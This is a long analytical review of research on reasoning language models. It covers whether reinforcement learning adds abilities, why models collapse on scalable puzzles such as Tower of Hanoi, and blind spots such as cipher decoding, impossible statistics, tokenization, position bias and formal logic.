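Yue and colleagues found separate evidence that training on traces adds abilities. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces scored clearly higher than its base model at every *k* they plotted. Many reasoning models were trained this way, including Olmo 3 Think and the smaller Qwen3 models used in much of the evidence comparing thinking on and off. These models may therefore not share their base models' limits, even if reinforcement learning adds no abilities.

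A teacher can also help when every sampled answer is wrong, which leaves reinforcement learning with no training signal. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, a group of 16 samples will contain a correct answer less than 2% of the time, so the hardest problems provide the least training.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to overcome this. In each of three rounds, they sampled up to 256 answers per training problem to find the limit of what the model could solve, trained it on 20 to 43 teacher-written solutions to problems near that limit, and then applied reinforcement learning to problems of suitable difficulty. Averaged over five models, pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 test problems that the starting models had failed to solve in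 256 tries, 226 became solvable. But 350 problems were unsolved after training, so the models must also have lost the ability to solve 38 that they could solve before.

The gains don't show that reinforcement learning alone can add abilities, because the teacher's solutions, though few, might be responsible. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. One of the five models had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, yet it solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on the first try. Qwen3-8B also scored 0% at pass@1 and only 23% at pass@256, although Zhang and colleagues measured 20% at pass@1 for its base version. If something in the test, such as a tight token limit, suppressed the starting models' answers, training may have recovered abilities they already had. The study shows that adding a few teacher solutions can reverse the usual decline in pass@256, but 226 is an unreliable count of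 new abilities.

### From small models to the frontier

The largest models in these experiments have 32 billion parameters, most of the tests are in mathematics, and many of the training runs last a few hundred steps. Within that range, the studies show that reinforcement learning can nearly double a model's accuracy without expanding the set of problems it can solve in 256 tries. They can't establish such a limit for the strongest models. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would change their result, and they suggest that training through multi-turn interaction with an environment might produce abilities that training on single answers does not.

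Longer tasks could change the result even if training adds no new single-step abilities. Suppose a solution takes 100 steps and a base model gets each one right 90% of the time. It finishes correctly about 3 times in 100,000, so its pass@256 is below 1%. If training raises the accuracy of each step to 99%, the model finishes correctly 37% of the time on its first try. The base model could do each step but would almost never complete the whole solution, so whether the trained model has a new ability is partly a matter of definition. The base model's failures at *k* = 256 would be a poor guide to where the trained model will fail.

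The mathematical proofs of 2026 are long solutions of this kind, but they don't show how much of the models' ability came from reinforcement learning. Researchers would have to sample the base models many times on the same problems to find out, and the developers have not released those base models.

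## Why reasoning models break down on long puzzles

Puzzles with fixed rules and an adjustable size directly test whether a model can produce long solutions, because a larger version needs more moves but no new rules. In the best-known test of this kind, reasoning models from 2025 solved larger puzzles than their non-reasoning counterparts, but they also failed completely once the puzzles were large enough. Critics correctly blamed the test for the failures on some of the puzzles, but most of the failures need another explanation. Small errors that add up over many moves can account for many of these.

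### Four puzzles of adjustable size

The test comes from *The Illusion of Thinking*, which Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published in June 2025 and later revised to answer critics. It uses four puzzles, each with a size *N*.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *N* disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ᴺ − 1 |
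| Checker Jumping | Make *N* red and *N* blue checkers change places along a line with one empty space, moving only forwards | (*N* + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry *N* actors and their *N* agents across a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for *N* = 3, then roughly proportional to *N* |
| Blocks World | Rearrange *N* blocks from two stacks into one, moving only the top block of a stack | Roughly proportional to *N* |

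The main comparisons were Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking on versus off, and DeepSeek-R1 versus DeepSeek-V3. Each model had about 25 tries at each puzzle size and up to 64,000 tokens per try. A program checked every move, and solutions did not have to be the shortest possible.

On the smallest puzzles, the non-reasoning models matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better, even when the non-reasoning models could spend the same number of tokens on several tries. On the largest puzzles, every model scored zero. With thinking on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect at Tower of Hanoi with 5 disks (31 moves), but the reasoning models started to fail at 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves).

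Traces became shorter near the point of collapse, even though the models had plenty of tokens left. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Claude. The content of Claude's traces also changed with the number of disks. With up to four disks, Claude often found the right solution early and then kept trying wrong ones. With five to seven, later attempts were somewhat more likely to be right than earlier ones. With eight or more, almost no attempts were right.

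The position of the first wrong move gives a finer comparison than the score. On average, the thinking models made their first wrong move later on all four puzzles, as the delay view predicts. But its position also varied more in these models, and on the largest puzzles the non-thinking models sometimes got further before going wrong, so thinking didn't simply delay every failure.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

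Lawsen, who credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing, first argued that the models failed because they ran out of tokens. In the original comment, Lawsen assumed that a model rewrites the whole list of moves at every step, which would use up the 64,000-token limit at 6 or 7 disks. Readers pointed out that models don't do this. In the corrected version, Lawsen allows 10 tokens per move, so 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and fit within the limit. Lawsen also acknowledges that most models failed before 9 disks, well within the limit.

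That leaves the weaker claim that models stop early because the answer would be long. Lawsen quotes a response that broke off "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues reply that the first wrong move comes much too early for length to be the problem. With 8 disks it typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255, and with 10 disks around move 100 of 1,023. This is a good answer for responses that contain an illegal move, because a model that only stopped early would leave a short but legal list. The plots of first failures don't show how many responses contained an illegal move and how many only stopped early.

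Lawsen was right to object that some of the River Crossing puzzles were unsolvable. With a three-seat boat, there is no solution for more than five pairs. But Shojaee and colleagues still point to failures on smaller puzzles. These start at three pairs, where most models went wrong, often by the fourth of 11 moves.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro only on solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle, with ten tries at each. With a two-seat boat, the puzzle is solvable only up to three pairs, and the model had little trouble with these versions. The early failures in the Apple study therefore look like a weakness of particular models. With a four-seat boat, Gemini reliably solved the puzzle for 100 pairs, but the hardest version had only five pairs and a three-seat boat.

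The result for 100 pairs is less impressive than it sounds, because a four-seat boat makes the puzzle simple. One pair can take each of the others across in turn and come back for the next. This takes 197 crossings, but nobody is separated from their own agent, so a model can repeat the same two moves without checking who is on which bank. This method doesn't work for five pairs in a three-seat boat. The length of the solution is therefore a poor guide to how difficult a puzzle is, as Lawsen had also argued.

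A smaller objection concerns Blocks World. Lawsen quotes the prompt as requiring the minimum sequence of moves, which is much harder than finding any valid sequence, although the grader accepted any valid one. The prompt printed in the revised Apple paper no longer contains the word "minimum". The paper's replies to critics don't mention the change, so it is unclear which wording was used to get the results.

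### Knowing the procedure and carrying it out

Lawsen also asked several models to write a program that prints the solution for 15 disks instead of listing all 32,767 moves. The models were very accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen admits there were too few trials for firm statistics. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are standard and probably appear in the training data, and that they wanted to test whether models could carry out the steps without tools.

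The programs are good evidence that the models knew a correct procedure, which rules out one explanation of the collapse, but they don't show that a model can apply the procedure hundreds of times without a mistake. Sinha and colleagues draw this distinction between planning and execution, and the failure on Tower of Hanoi seems to be mostly one of execution.

Shojaee and colleagues also tested the models with an algorithm in the prompt. Performance hardly changed on Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping, and it still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. For Tower of Hanoi, we would expect this if the models already knew the algorithm and failed to execute it.

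The Checker Jumping result is harder to interpret because the algorithm in that prompt is a search that tries every possible move and backs up at dead ends. Following it could take many more steps than the solution itself, so a model might reasonably do no better with it. A rule that gives the next move directly would have been a fairer test of whether models can follow instructions.

### How small errors add up

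Sinha and colleagues' formula, which assumes that errors are independent and never corrected, applies to Tower of Hanoi. With *N* disks, the chance of success is the accuracy per move raised to the power 2ᴺ − 1, the minimum number of moves. Each extra disk roughly doubles that number, so even a small error rate soon makes success unlikely.

| Disks | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
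|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | practically 0% | 2% | 66% |

Lawsen does a similar calculation per token but doesn't endorse it as an explanation, because it assumes that models can't notice their limits and adapt. Even so, this kind of calculation fits some of the Apple results well. DeepSeek-R1 solved the 8-disk puzzle 18.2% of the time, which corresponds to about 99.3% accuracy per move. At that accuracy, it would succeed 43% of the time with 7 disks, 3% with 9 and 0.1% with 10. On a graph, this would look like a sudden collapse even though the model's accuracy per move stays the same.

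The same calculation explains why the first mistake comes so early in a long solution. At 99.3% accuracy per move, half of all attempts go wrong within about 100 moves, whether the full solution has 255 moves or 1,023. Shojaee and colleagues rightly use the early mistakes as evidence against output limits, but a small constant error rate would produce them.

They also tried to rule out random sampling as the cause by running DeepSeek-R1 with greedy decoding (a temperature of zero). It still collapsed, at 8 disks instead of 9. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing the randomness doesn't make the most probable token correct, so mistakes can still add up. The study also uses only one starting position for each number of disks, so repeated runs at temperature zero amount to little more than a single attempt. A model that succeeds 18.2% of the time would fail a single attempt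 about four times out of five.

Accumulated error alone does not explain why models fail at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. At 99.9% accuracy per move, a model would complete the solution 99% of the time. It would fail at least half the time only if its accuracy were below 94% per move, so the models that failed must have been much less accurate per move than they were in Tower of Hanoi. In Tower of Hanoi the next move follows from a simple rule, whereas in River Crossing the model has to look ahead and check who would be left with whom. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the training data also contained fewer examples of River Crossing.

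A constant error rate also can't explain why traces become shorter near the collapse, or why Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks but after move 100 with 10. The model seems to have approached the larger puzzle differently from the start.

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) also compares where models go wrong. The benchmark generates new problems and limits their size so that the solution fits within each model's token budget. On a 127-move Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the paper reports that standard models failed at step 23 and reasoning models at step 89. If errors arrive at a roughly constant rate, the reasoning models made about a quarter as many per move. They were much more reliable but still failed before the end, as the delay view predicts.

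### Solving the puzzle in pieces

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with 3 to 10 disks, asking for only a few moves at a time. Each new prompt started from the position the model had reached, and they ran ten trials at each size. The model still failed consistently from about 8 disks, which suggests that long answers alone do not explain the failures.

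This is strong evidence against the output limit as the main cause, because no single answer was long. It doesn't rule out accumulated error, because the model still had to get all 255 moves right across the separate prompts. Tokens per prompt also fell on the puzzles that the model couldn't solve. Avoidance of long answers can't easily explain that drop, since every answer was short. However, trials that failed early contributed only their first few prompts to the average.

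The researchers then had two copies of the model take turns. This setup did worse and had problems from 4 disks onwards. In most of the failed trials, the copies made legal moves but went back and forth between the same positions. Breaking a task into pieces can therefore cause new failures, because a model that handles only the next few moves may not keep to an overall plan.

Su, Marques and colleagues (2025), in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, further reduced the burden on models. They first had models write full solutions for up to 8 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better with thinking than without it, and DeepSeek-R1 did better than DeepSeek-V3.1, but accuracy collapsed for all four as the number of disks grew. No response reached the 30,000-token limit.

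In the second part, the models played the puzzle one move at a time. A program blocked illegal moves and reported the new position after each legal one, so the models no longer had to remember where the disks were. Their accuracy collapsed on smaller puzzles than before, and they often got stuck in loops. With 8 disks, when a model returned to a position, it repeated an earlier sequence of moves about 40% of the time, even though its full history was in the prompt.

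Su and colleagues suggest that reasoning models might behave the same way, but they ran the interactive part only with Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking and with DeepSeek-V3.1, and they ran each test once. The experiment is reasonable evidence that these two models failed for some reason other than losing track of the disks. It can't show whether a reasoning model would use the reported positions to escape the loops, which is the most important question here.

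### Losing track of the state

The calculation above assumes that the error rate is the same at every step. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue that the error rate rises as a trace gets longer, because the model has to recover the current state of the problem from more and more of its own text.

Their main test gives a model a list of 8, 12 or 16 items and asks it to reach a target order by swapping neighbours. The task needs almost no planning, because swapping any two neighbours that are in the wrong order brings the list one step closer to the target. The difficulty lies in keeping track of the list's order after each swap. The researchers tested 12 models on 5,000 such puzzles and recorded the number of swaps at which accuracy fell to 50%, which they call the deterministic horizon.

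The horizon was 28 to 31 swaps for the four reasoning models and 19 to 28 for the other eight. The reasoning models solved 37–42% of the puzzles that needed over 20 swaps, compared with 17–35% for the others. The models also differ in size and maker, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that reasoning helped only modestly on this task.

For GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, the researchers estimate the error rate at step *d* as 0.02 + 0.001*d*. The chance of completing *d* steps without a mistake is then at most about

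exp(−0.02*d* − 0.0005*d*²)

At 30 steps, this gives 35%, close to the observed 34%. A constant error rate of 2% per step would give about 55%. Errors were also more likely just after another error (8.9%) than after a correct step (3.1%).

The rising error rate fits the data better, but its cause is less certain. The puzzles that needed more swaps also tended to use longer lists, so the model had more to track at each step. Guo and colleagues point this out, but they found similar horizons on tasks where the amount to track stayed fixed. They also found that attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, became more spread out as traces grew. They calculate that this spreading accounts for only about 11% of the rise in errors, and they did not separately measure the process that would have to account for the rest.

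Output length could confound the results here too, because each visible response was limited to 8,192 tokens. According to the paper, the hidden reasoning of o3, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did not count towards this limit. The researchers didn't record how often the limit cut responses off across the whole study, but only 12 of 2,880 sampled failed traces had been cut off or had timed out. The limit may have lowered some scores on the longest puzzles, but it is unlikely to explain a horizon of 20 to 30 swaps.

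Another reason for some caution about the exact horizons is that GPT-4o solved more of the puzzles that needed over 20 swaps than Llama-3.3-70B did (28.3% against 24.6%), even though its horizon is shorter (22 against 28). Both results can be true only if Llama's accuracy drops very steeply just after its horizon and GPT-4o's declines gradually.

Guo and colleagues conclude that the transformer architecture limits how well models do on long puzzles. Encouraging models to reason for longer raised accuracy by at most about one point. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 correct solutions raised its accuracy on the longer puzzles by 0.9 points. But the training experiment used only one small model and one modest training set, so it is weak evidence about the architecture's limits.

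Results on other tasks are also evidence against a fixed limit of about 30 steps. DeepSeek-R1 has a horizon of 29 swaps here, but it got much further on Sinha and colleagues' running-total task. That task requires tracking only one number, while the swap task requires tracking the order of 16 items, which can be arranged in about 21 trillion ways. How far a model gets probably depends on how much information it has to carry from one step to the next. The architecture may set a different limit for each kind of task rather than a single limit for all of them.

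Access to a program that solves the puzzle removed most of the difficulty, raising the 12 models' accuracy on the longer puzzles from 17–42% to 76–94%. The program returns the whole solution, so this gain is an upper limit on the benefit of tools. The remaining errors were mistakes in calling the program or copying its answer.

### What a better model would look like

None of these experiments includes a model released in 2026, so the puzzle sizes at which models collapse were measured only on older models. Bubeck says OpenAI's newer models no longer have the problem, which would be easy to check by rerunning the Apple puzzles on them with thinking on and off.

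Such a test should count correct moves as well as disks. Each disk doubles the number of moves, so a model that makes a tenth as many errors per move would fail only about three disks later. On a graph of disks solved, that tenfold improvement in reliability could look like almost no improvement. If newer models differ only in making fewer errors per move, they should fail later by about the amount the formula predicts, and their first mistakes should come correspondingly later. If they have learned to check the position and repair mistakes, they should do better than the formula predicts from their error rate per move, and an early wrong move would no longer ruin the solution.

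## Blind spots that remain when a model reasons

Long puzzles give a model many chances to make a mistake. Reasoning models also fail on some short tasks because a feature of the question misleads them. The right answer may be improbable text, a bad source may sound rigorous, or tokenization may hide the letters of a word. Reasoning fixes some of these weaknesses but barely reduces others.

### Ciphers with improbable answers

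A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 3, CAT becomes FDW. To decode FDW, you move each letter back three places (F to C, D to A, W to T). The rule works for any string, so FDX decodes to CAU just as easily.

In 2023, McCoy and colleagues predicted that language models would do worse when the correct answer is an improbable string like CAU, because their training rewards them for producing probable text. Suppose a model's imperfect decoding favours CAU over CAT by 9 to 1, but CAT is 100 times as common in text. Combining the two by Bayes' rule favours CAT by 100 to 9, so the model would give the wrong answer about 92% of the time. If the model applied the decoding rule exactly, the encoded letters would rule out CAT, however common it is.

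*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) includes an example that fits this account. GPT-4o correctly explained that it had to shift each letter of "udnler coptzh" back by three, but then answered "ranker zlmqwe". The second word is right, but the first should be "rakibo". The model instead wrote an English word that starts with the same two letters.

Asking a model to write out its steps doesn't remove the effect of answer probability on accuracy. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, told GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 to decode seven-letter strings one letter at a time. The answers ranged from common words such as "shrines" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". GPT-4's accuracy varied from 26% to 70% depending on how probable the answer was. Every answer was two tokens long in GPT-4's tokenizer, so token count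 can't explain the difference.

GPT-4 seemed to be following the procedure, though with errors. Its accuracy fell as the shift grew and recovered towards 25, where moving one letter forward is the same as moving 25 back. Accuracy also jumped at 13, the shift that internet forums use to hide spoilers, which suggests some memorisation. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same arithmetic on a list of numbers, it was nearly perfect. The numerical version removes two obstacles at once, because the model no longer has to recall each letter's place in the alphabet and no list of numbers resembles a familiar word.

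None of those three models is a reasoning model. When McCoy and colleagues tested the preview version of o1 in 2024, it decoded 92% of the messages with the most probable answers and 47% of those with the least probable. It also tended to write more tokens when the answer was improbable, on this task and three others, such as reversing a list of words, but the extra reasoning evidently didn't make up for the difficulty. OpenAI hid the reasoning traces, so the researchers couldn't tell where the bias entered.

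Later reasoning models are better at the cipher, but it is less clear whether the effect of probability has disappeared. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) reused Prabhakar and colleagues' data, with 25 words at each of the 25 shifts. GPT-4o scored 79.5%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 93.6% at low effort and 98.4% at high effort, so more reasoning removed three-quarters of its errors. However, all these words came from the most probable group, on which o1 had already done well. The results show that o3-mini can apply the rule across all the shifts, but not how it would do on less probable strings such as "xcbrouw".

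*CipherBank* (2025) is weak evidence that the problem extended beyond simple shifts. On two harder ciphers, it found high error rates on names in all the models it analysed, including o1. Names are hard to guess from context, so a model that relies partly on guessing should get them wrong more often. Researchers could test whether the effect persists in current models by running them on the improbable strings that Prabhakar and colleagues have already released.

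### Judgements made before the trace

The way someone presents a claim can also mislead a model. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, models read a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, then gave their own estimate. The three scenarios covered customer retention, advertising returns and the spread of a disease. One source, an analyst, sometimes described a sensible method but reported statistics that the method could not have produced.

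In the retention scenario, for example, the analyst with data on 2,400 accounts reports that 75% of customers stay, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. The standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400), or about 0.9 percentage points, so the interval should run from about 73.3% to 76.7%, nearly 60 times as wide as the one reported.

The study measures the analyst's influence with an index:

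influence = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

If the other sources average 82%, the analyst says 49% and the model answers 55%, the index is (55 − 82) / (49 − 82), or 0.82. A model that ignored the analyst would score 0.

The researchers turned thinking on and off in Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in Qwen3-32B. They report that impossible statistics had almost the same influence as valid ones in both modes. Thinking had more effect on how much a sensible method with valid statistics influenced the models, compared with a bare figure. Such a method raised Qwen's index by 0.24 with thinking on and 0.11 with it off. The difference between modes was much smaller for the Claude models, and was reversed for Haiku.

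All six models in the wider study could recognise the impossibly narrow interval when they were given only the analyst's claim and asked to review it. They identified it at least 95% of the time, but found the impossible statistic in the advertising scenario at most 23% of the time.

To see when the judgement forms, the researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activations. They tested Qwen3-32B and Olmo 3.1 Think at the last token of the prompt, before any reasoning. Probes trained on one scenario distinguished sensible from inappropriate methods in another, scoring 0.83 for Qwen and 0.92 for Olmo (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Probes for valid versus impossible statistics scored only 0.52 and 0.56. When the models were given a claim on its own, similar probes averaged 0.87 and 0.88 on valid versus impossible statistics. The probes could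 therefore detect this information when the claim was isolated, but not in the full conversation, either before or after the reasoning trace.

The researchers also made Qwen3-32B give its estimate without a trace. They added noise to the tokens that presented the analyst's claim, then restored the original activations one layer at a time to see at which layers the original estimate came back. The pattern was almost the same for valid and impossible statistics. These experiments show that the faulty judgement exists before the trace and is enough to produce a faulty estimate. The researchers acknowledge that the experiments don't show that this judgement controls the estimate after a long trace. The model might reach the same conclusion again while reasoning.

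Models sometimes noticed the problem in their reasoning traces but often disregarded it. In the retention scenario, they questioned the impossible interval in 12–29% of traces, depending on the model, and 48–77% of those traces still endorsed the analyst. Opus 4.5 called the interval "extraordinarily narrow" and then described the analyst's figure as "the most methodologically rigorous". In the other two scenarios, the models questioned the statistics in at most about 6% of traces.

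The scenarios differ in an important way that the averages don't show. The table gives the analyst's share of the four sources' total influence with thinking on. Equal weighting would give 25%.

| Scenario and model | Sensible method, no statistics | With valid statistics | With impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention, Opus 4.5 | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Retention, Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 66% | 44% |
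| Retention, Qwen3-32B | 33% | 44% | 40% |
| Disease, Opus 4.5 | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Disease, Sonnet 4.5 | 76% | 84% | 88% |
| Disease, Qwen3-32B | 55% | 63% | 65% |

In the retention scenario, Opus and Sonnet gave impossible statistics no more weight than no statistics, as a careful reader should. In the disease scenario, the impossible figure is a correlation of 0.97, higher than such noisy measurements allow, and both models gave it more weight than a valid one. Only the disease result is fairly called a blind spot. The comparison with thinking on and off pools the scenarios, so it doesn't show whether thinking produced the sensible discount in the retention scenario. The pooled gap may also be larger than the reported maximum of 0.03, because in a separate baseline Sonnet's index was 0.64 for impossible statistics and 0.72 for valid ones.

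Asking models to verify that each source's numbers were consistent helped at least one of them. Opus's index fell from 0.67 to 0.43 for impossible statistics, but only from 0.68 to 0.63 for valid ones. Sonnet became about equally suspicious of both kinds, and Haiku hardly changed. The paper concludes that no prompt made models selectively sceptical, but Opus's result looks fairly selective to me.

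Reasoning training did little to improve how well models check numbers. Between the first and last stages of Olmo's reasoning training, the difference in influence between sensible and inappropriate methods grew from 0.44 to 0.61, while the difference between valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06. The paper suggests that this training teaches models to reason from the numbers in a question without checking them, which makes sense if the training problems rarely contain false numbers.

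### Letters hidden inside tokens

Other weaknesses arise because models receive text as tokens rather than letters. Gemma4-31B's tokenizer splits "undeclared" into "unde", "cl" and "ared". To count the word's ten letters, the model has to have learned which letters each token contains, and it counted 11. Reasoning can help because the model can spell out the word in its trace, with one token per letter, and then count the letters.

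*SyntaxBench* tests this kind of skill on English words and on random strings of the same length. Of 197 comparisons across models, tasks and settings, 25 showed a significant difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those. Tokenizers cut random strings into smaller pieces (about 1.9 characters per token, against 3.2 for English), so the result supports the idea that grouping letters into tokens makes them harder for models to identify.

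The paper's other evidence for this idea is less clear. With thinking off, models counted the letters correctly in 97.7% of one-token English words but only 46.2% of words with six or more tokens. With thinking on, the same figures were 100% and 75%. Models did best on one-token words even though they see none of the letters in those words separately, perhaps because they had learned the lengths of common words. Words with more tokens are also usually longer and rarer. The two modes include different models, so comparing 46.2% with 75% doesn't measure the effect of thinking.

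Qwen3.6-27B provides the best comparison of the two modes. In the table, "examples" means solved examples in the prompt.

| Task | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Counting letters, four examples | 98.0% | 100% |
| Recognising palindromes, no examples | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| Recognising palindromes, one example | 89.9% | 81.9% |
| Recognising palindromes, four examples | 95.2% | 88.6% |
| Edit distance, four examples | 32.8% | 29.8% |
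| Extracting text by position, four examples | 0% | 0% |

(Edit distance is the smallest number of single-letter changes that turns one string into another.)

Thinking made the model better at recognizing palindromes when the prompt had no examples but worse when it had some. The reported totals and odds ratio imply that, with four examples, thinking changed 55 of the 800 answers from right to wrong and only 2 from wrong to right. In almost all the new errors, the model rejected a real palindrome. Both modes used the same weights and all the answers were readable, so this is good evidence that thinking did the harm, but the harm depends on the prompt.

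The results for the other two models the paper compares are much harder to interpret. The paper records zero thinking tokens for Gemma4-31B, whose scores on four tasks barely changed between modes. The count may be faulty, since it is also zero on several tasks for GPT-OSS-20B, which ran only with thinking on. Still, Gemma may not have reasoned at all, so its scores are weak evidence that reasoning makes no difference.

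The paper's main evidence that thinking helps comes from DeepSeek-R1-32B, which found the longest string in a list 43% of the time in its "non-thinking" setting and 99.8% of the time with thinking. But this model reasons in both settings. The non-thinking runs had a limit of 2,048 tokens instead of 8,192, and the grading program could not parse more than a third of their answers across all tasks. Much of the difference may come from answers that were cut off or badly formatted.

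No model could reliably extract the text between two character positions in a document. The English documents averaged over 2,000 characters, and the best score with four examples was 6.75%. A model could try to number the characters one by one in its trace, but DeepSeek-R1-32B wrote only 381 thinking tokens on average, far too few to do this for most of these documents. Its failures are therefore weak evidence about whether a model that counted the characters could succeed.

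### Options and documents in a different order

Reasoning works better against position bias, the tendency of a model's accuracy to depend on where information appears in the prompt. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) moved the right answer among options A to D in multiple-choice questions. When Qwen3-1.7B answered directly after seeing five examples, its accuracy was 56.9 points lower with the right answer at B than at A. Larger models' accuracy usually varied less with the answer's position, and DeepSeek-V3.2's varied even less with thinking on.

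Prompting a model to think step by step gave less consistent results. Without examples, it reduced the largest gap between positions from 12.1 to 2.7 points for Qwen3-235B, but increased it from 1.6 to 3.4 for DeepSeek-V3.2 in non-thinking mode.

The researchers also gave models 20 documents, only one of which had been chosen because it contained the answer, and varied that document's position. They found 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with thinking. In 25 of these, the non-thinking version had failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in 18 it had overlooked the most relevant one. The reason for the improvement was unclear in the other 22.

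These figures show where thinking helped, but they don't measure its overall effect because the analysis leaves out questions on which thinking did worse. The other 19 documents were picked at random from the same dataset, so I expect real conflicts to be uncommon. In some of the 25 cases, the model may have failed to recognise that a document was irrelevant. Reasoning probably still helps here because the trace can bring the useful passages together just before the answer, which makes their original order less important.

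### Noticing a problem and acting on it

Position bias is evidence against one possible explanation for these results, that reasoning fixes only the problems a model can detect. Comparing the options more carefully can reduce a model's bias towards option A even if the model doesn't detect that bias.

A model may also notice a problem and not act on it. In the retention scenario, Sonnet 4.5 questioned the impossible interval in 29% of its traces but still endorsed the analyst in about half of those, so a reader who saw the doubt would often predict the model's estimate incorrectly.

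*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) looked for moments when DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o both signalled a change of mind and changed their plan. Most traces had no such moment, and in most settings the traces with one were less accurate than those without. This is only weak evidence that changing plans doesn't help, because models may do it more often on difficult problems or after they have made a mistake.

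A better explanation is that reasoning helps when the trace includes a step that a quick answer skips and the final answer depends on that step. A question about 20 documents directly prompts the model to compare them, but nothing in the workplace chat prompts it to calculate how wide a confidence interval should be. This may be why an explicit instruction to check the numbers helped Opus.

The cipher shows a limit to this explanation. Prabhakar and colleagues told models to decode one letter at a time, which is the right procedure, but the probability of the answer still affected the models' accuracy, as the delay view would suggest.

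Researchers could test the explanation on the workplace chat by requiring a model to calculate the expected width of the interval before giving an estimate. If the model then relied on the analyst less only when the statistics were impossible, the missing calculation would have been the main problem. If it calculated the width correctly and still followed the analyst, the problem would be that it gave its own reasoning too little weight in its answer.

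## Tasks on which reasoning makes answers worse

In the workplace chat, the model often made the same mistake with reasoning as without it. On some other tasks, reasoning models score below their non-reasoning counterparts. Some of these results depend on what the researchers counted as correct, and others may come from a tight token limit or a very small sample. The best-supported loss is that reasoning makes models less likely to respond that they lack the information to answer.

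### Formal logic and everyday judgement

Ozeki and colleagues gave seven models 200 short inferences, 20 for each of ten patterns, and asked whether each conclusion follows from its premises. The models could answer yes, no or undetermined. In six of the patterns, formal logic and everyday judgement give different answers.

One of the six is a paradox that Alf Ross described in 1941, the inference from "you must tell the truth" to "you must tell the truth or lie". In the standard logic of obligation, "you must do A" means that A happens in every acceptable situation. If you tell the truth in every acceptable situation, then in every such situation you tell the truth or lie, so the inference is valid. People reject it because the conclusion sounds as if lying would satisfy the obligation.

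The table shows how often the models agreed with everyday judgement on six of the patterns, averaged over four reasoning and three non-reasoning models.

| Inference | People | Formal logic | Reasoning | Non-reasoning, step by step | Non-reasoning, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You must tell the truth, so you must tell the truth or lie | Reject | Valid | 12.5% | 50.0% | 3.3% |
| 2 + 2 is not 5, so if it is 5, there is a blue car outside | Reject | Valid | 1.3% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
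| You may have cake or fruit, so you may have cake | Accept | Invalid | 36.3% | 80.0% | 95.0% |
| It might be raining, so it might not be raining | Accept | Invalid | 2.5% | 41.7% | 61.7% |
| It is raining, so it is raining and cold | Reject | Invalid | 100% | 88.3% | 56.7% |
| It must be raining or snowing, so it must be raining | Reject | Invalid | 100% | 90.0% | 63.3% |

The reasoning models made no mistakes where formal logic and human judgment agree, and mostly followed formal logic where they disagree. The same difference appears between reasoning and instruction-tuned models that Ozeki and colleagues describe as sharing a base model. On the two patterns that logic accepts and people reject, the Qwen reasoning model matched human judgment 2.5% of the time, compared with 66.7% for its instruction-tuned counterpart reasoning step by step. For Olmo, the figures were 22.5% and 42.5%.

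Whether this is an error depends on what the user wants. The prompt asks whether one statement "follows from" another, and a student who accepted Ross's inference in a logic exam would be right. But someone who has been offered cake or fruit and asks an assistant whether they may have cake needs the everyday reading. Ozeki and colleagues assigned the everyday labels themselves, based on the logic and linguistics literature, without surveying people, and many people might hesitate over "it might be raining, so it might not be raining".

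A second experiment suggests that the models differ mainly in whether they use everyday interpretation or strict formal logic by default. When the prompt asked for an everyday interpretation, Olmo Think's agreement with everyday judgement on the 120 disputed items rose from 31% to 75%, and the Qwen reasoning model's rose from 28% to 76%. Two OpenAI open-weight models reached only about 50%. When the prompt asked for strict formal logic, the instruction-tuned Qwen model gave the formal answer 97.5% of the time. Most of these models can apply either standard when asked, so the low default scores are poor evidence that reasoning damaged their judgement.

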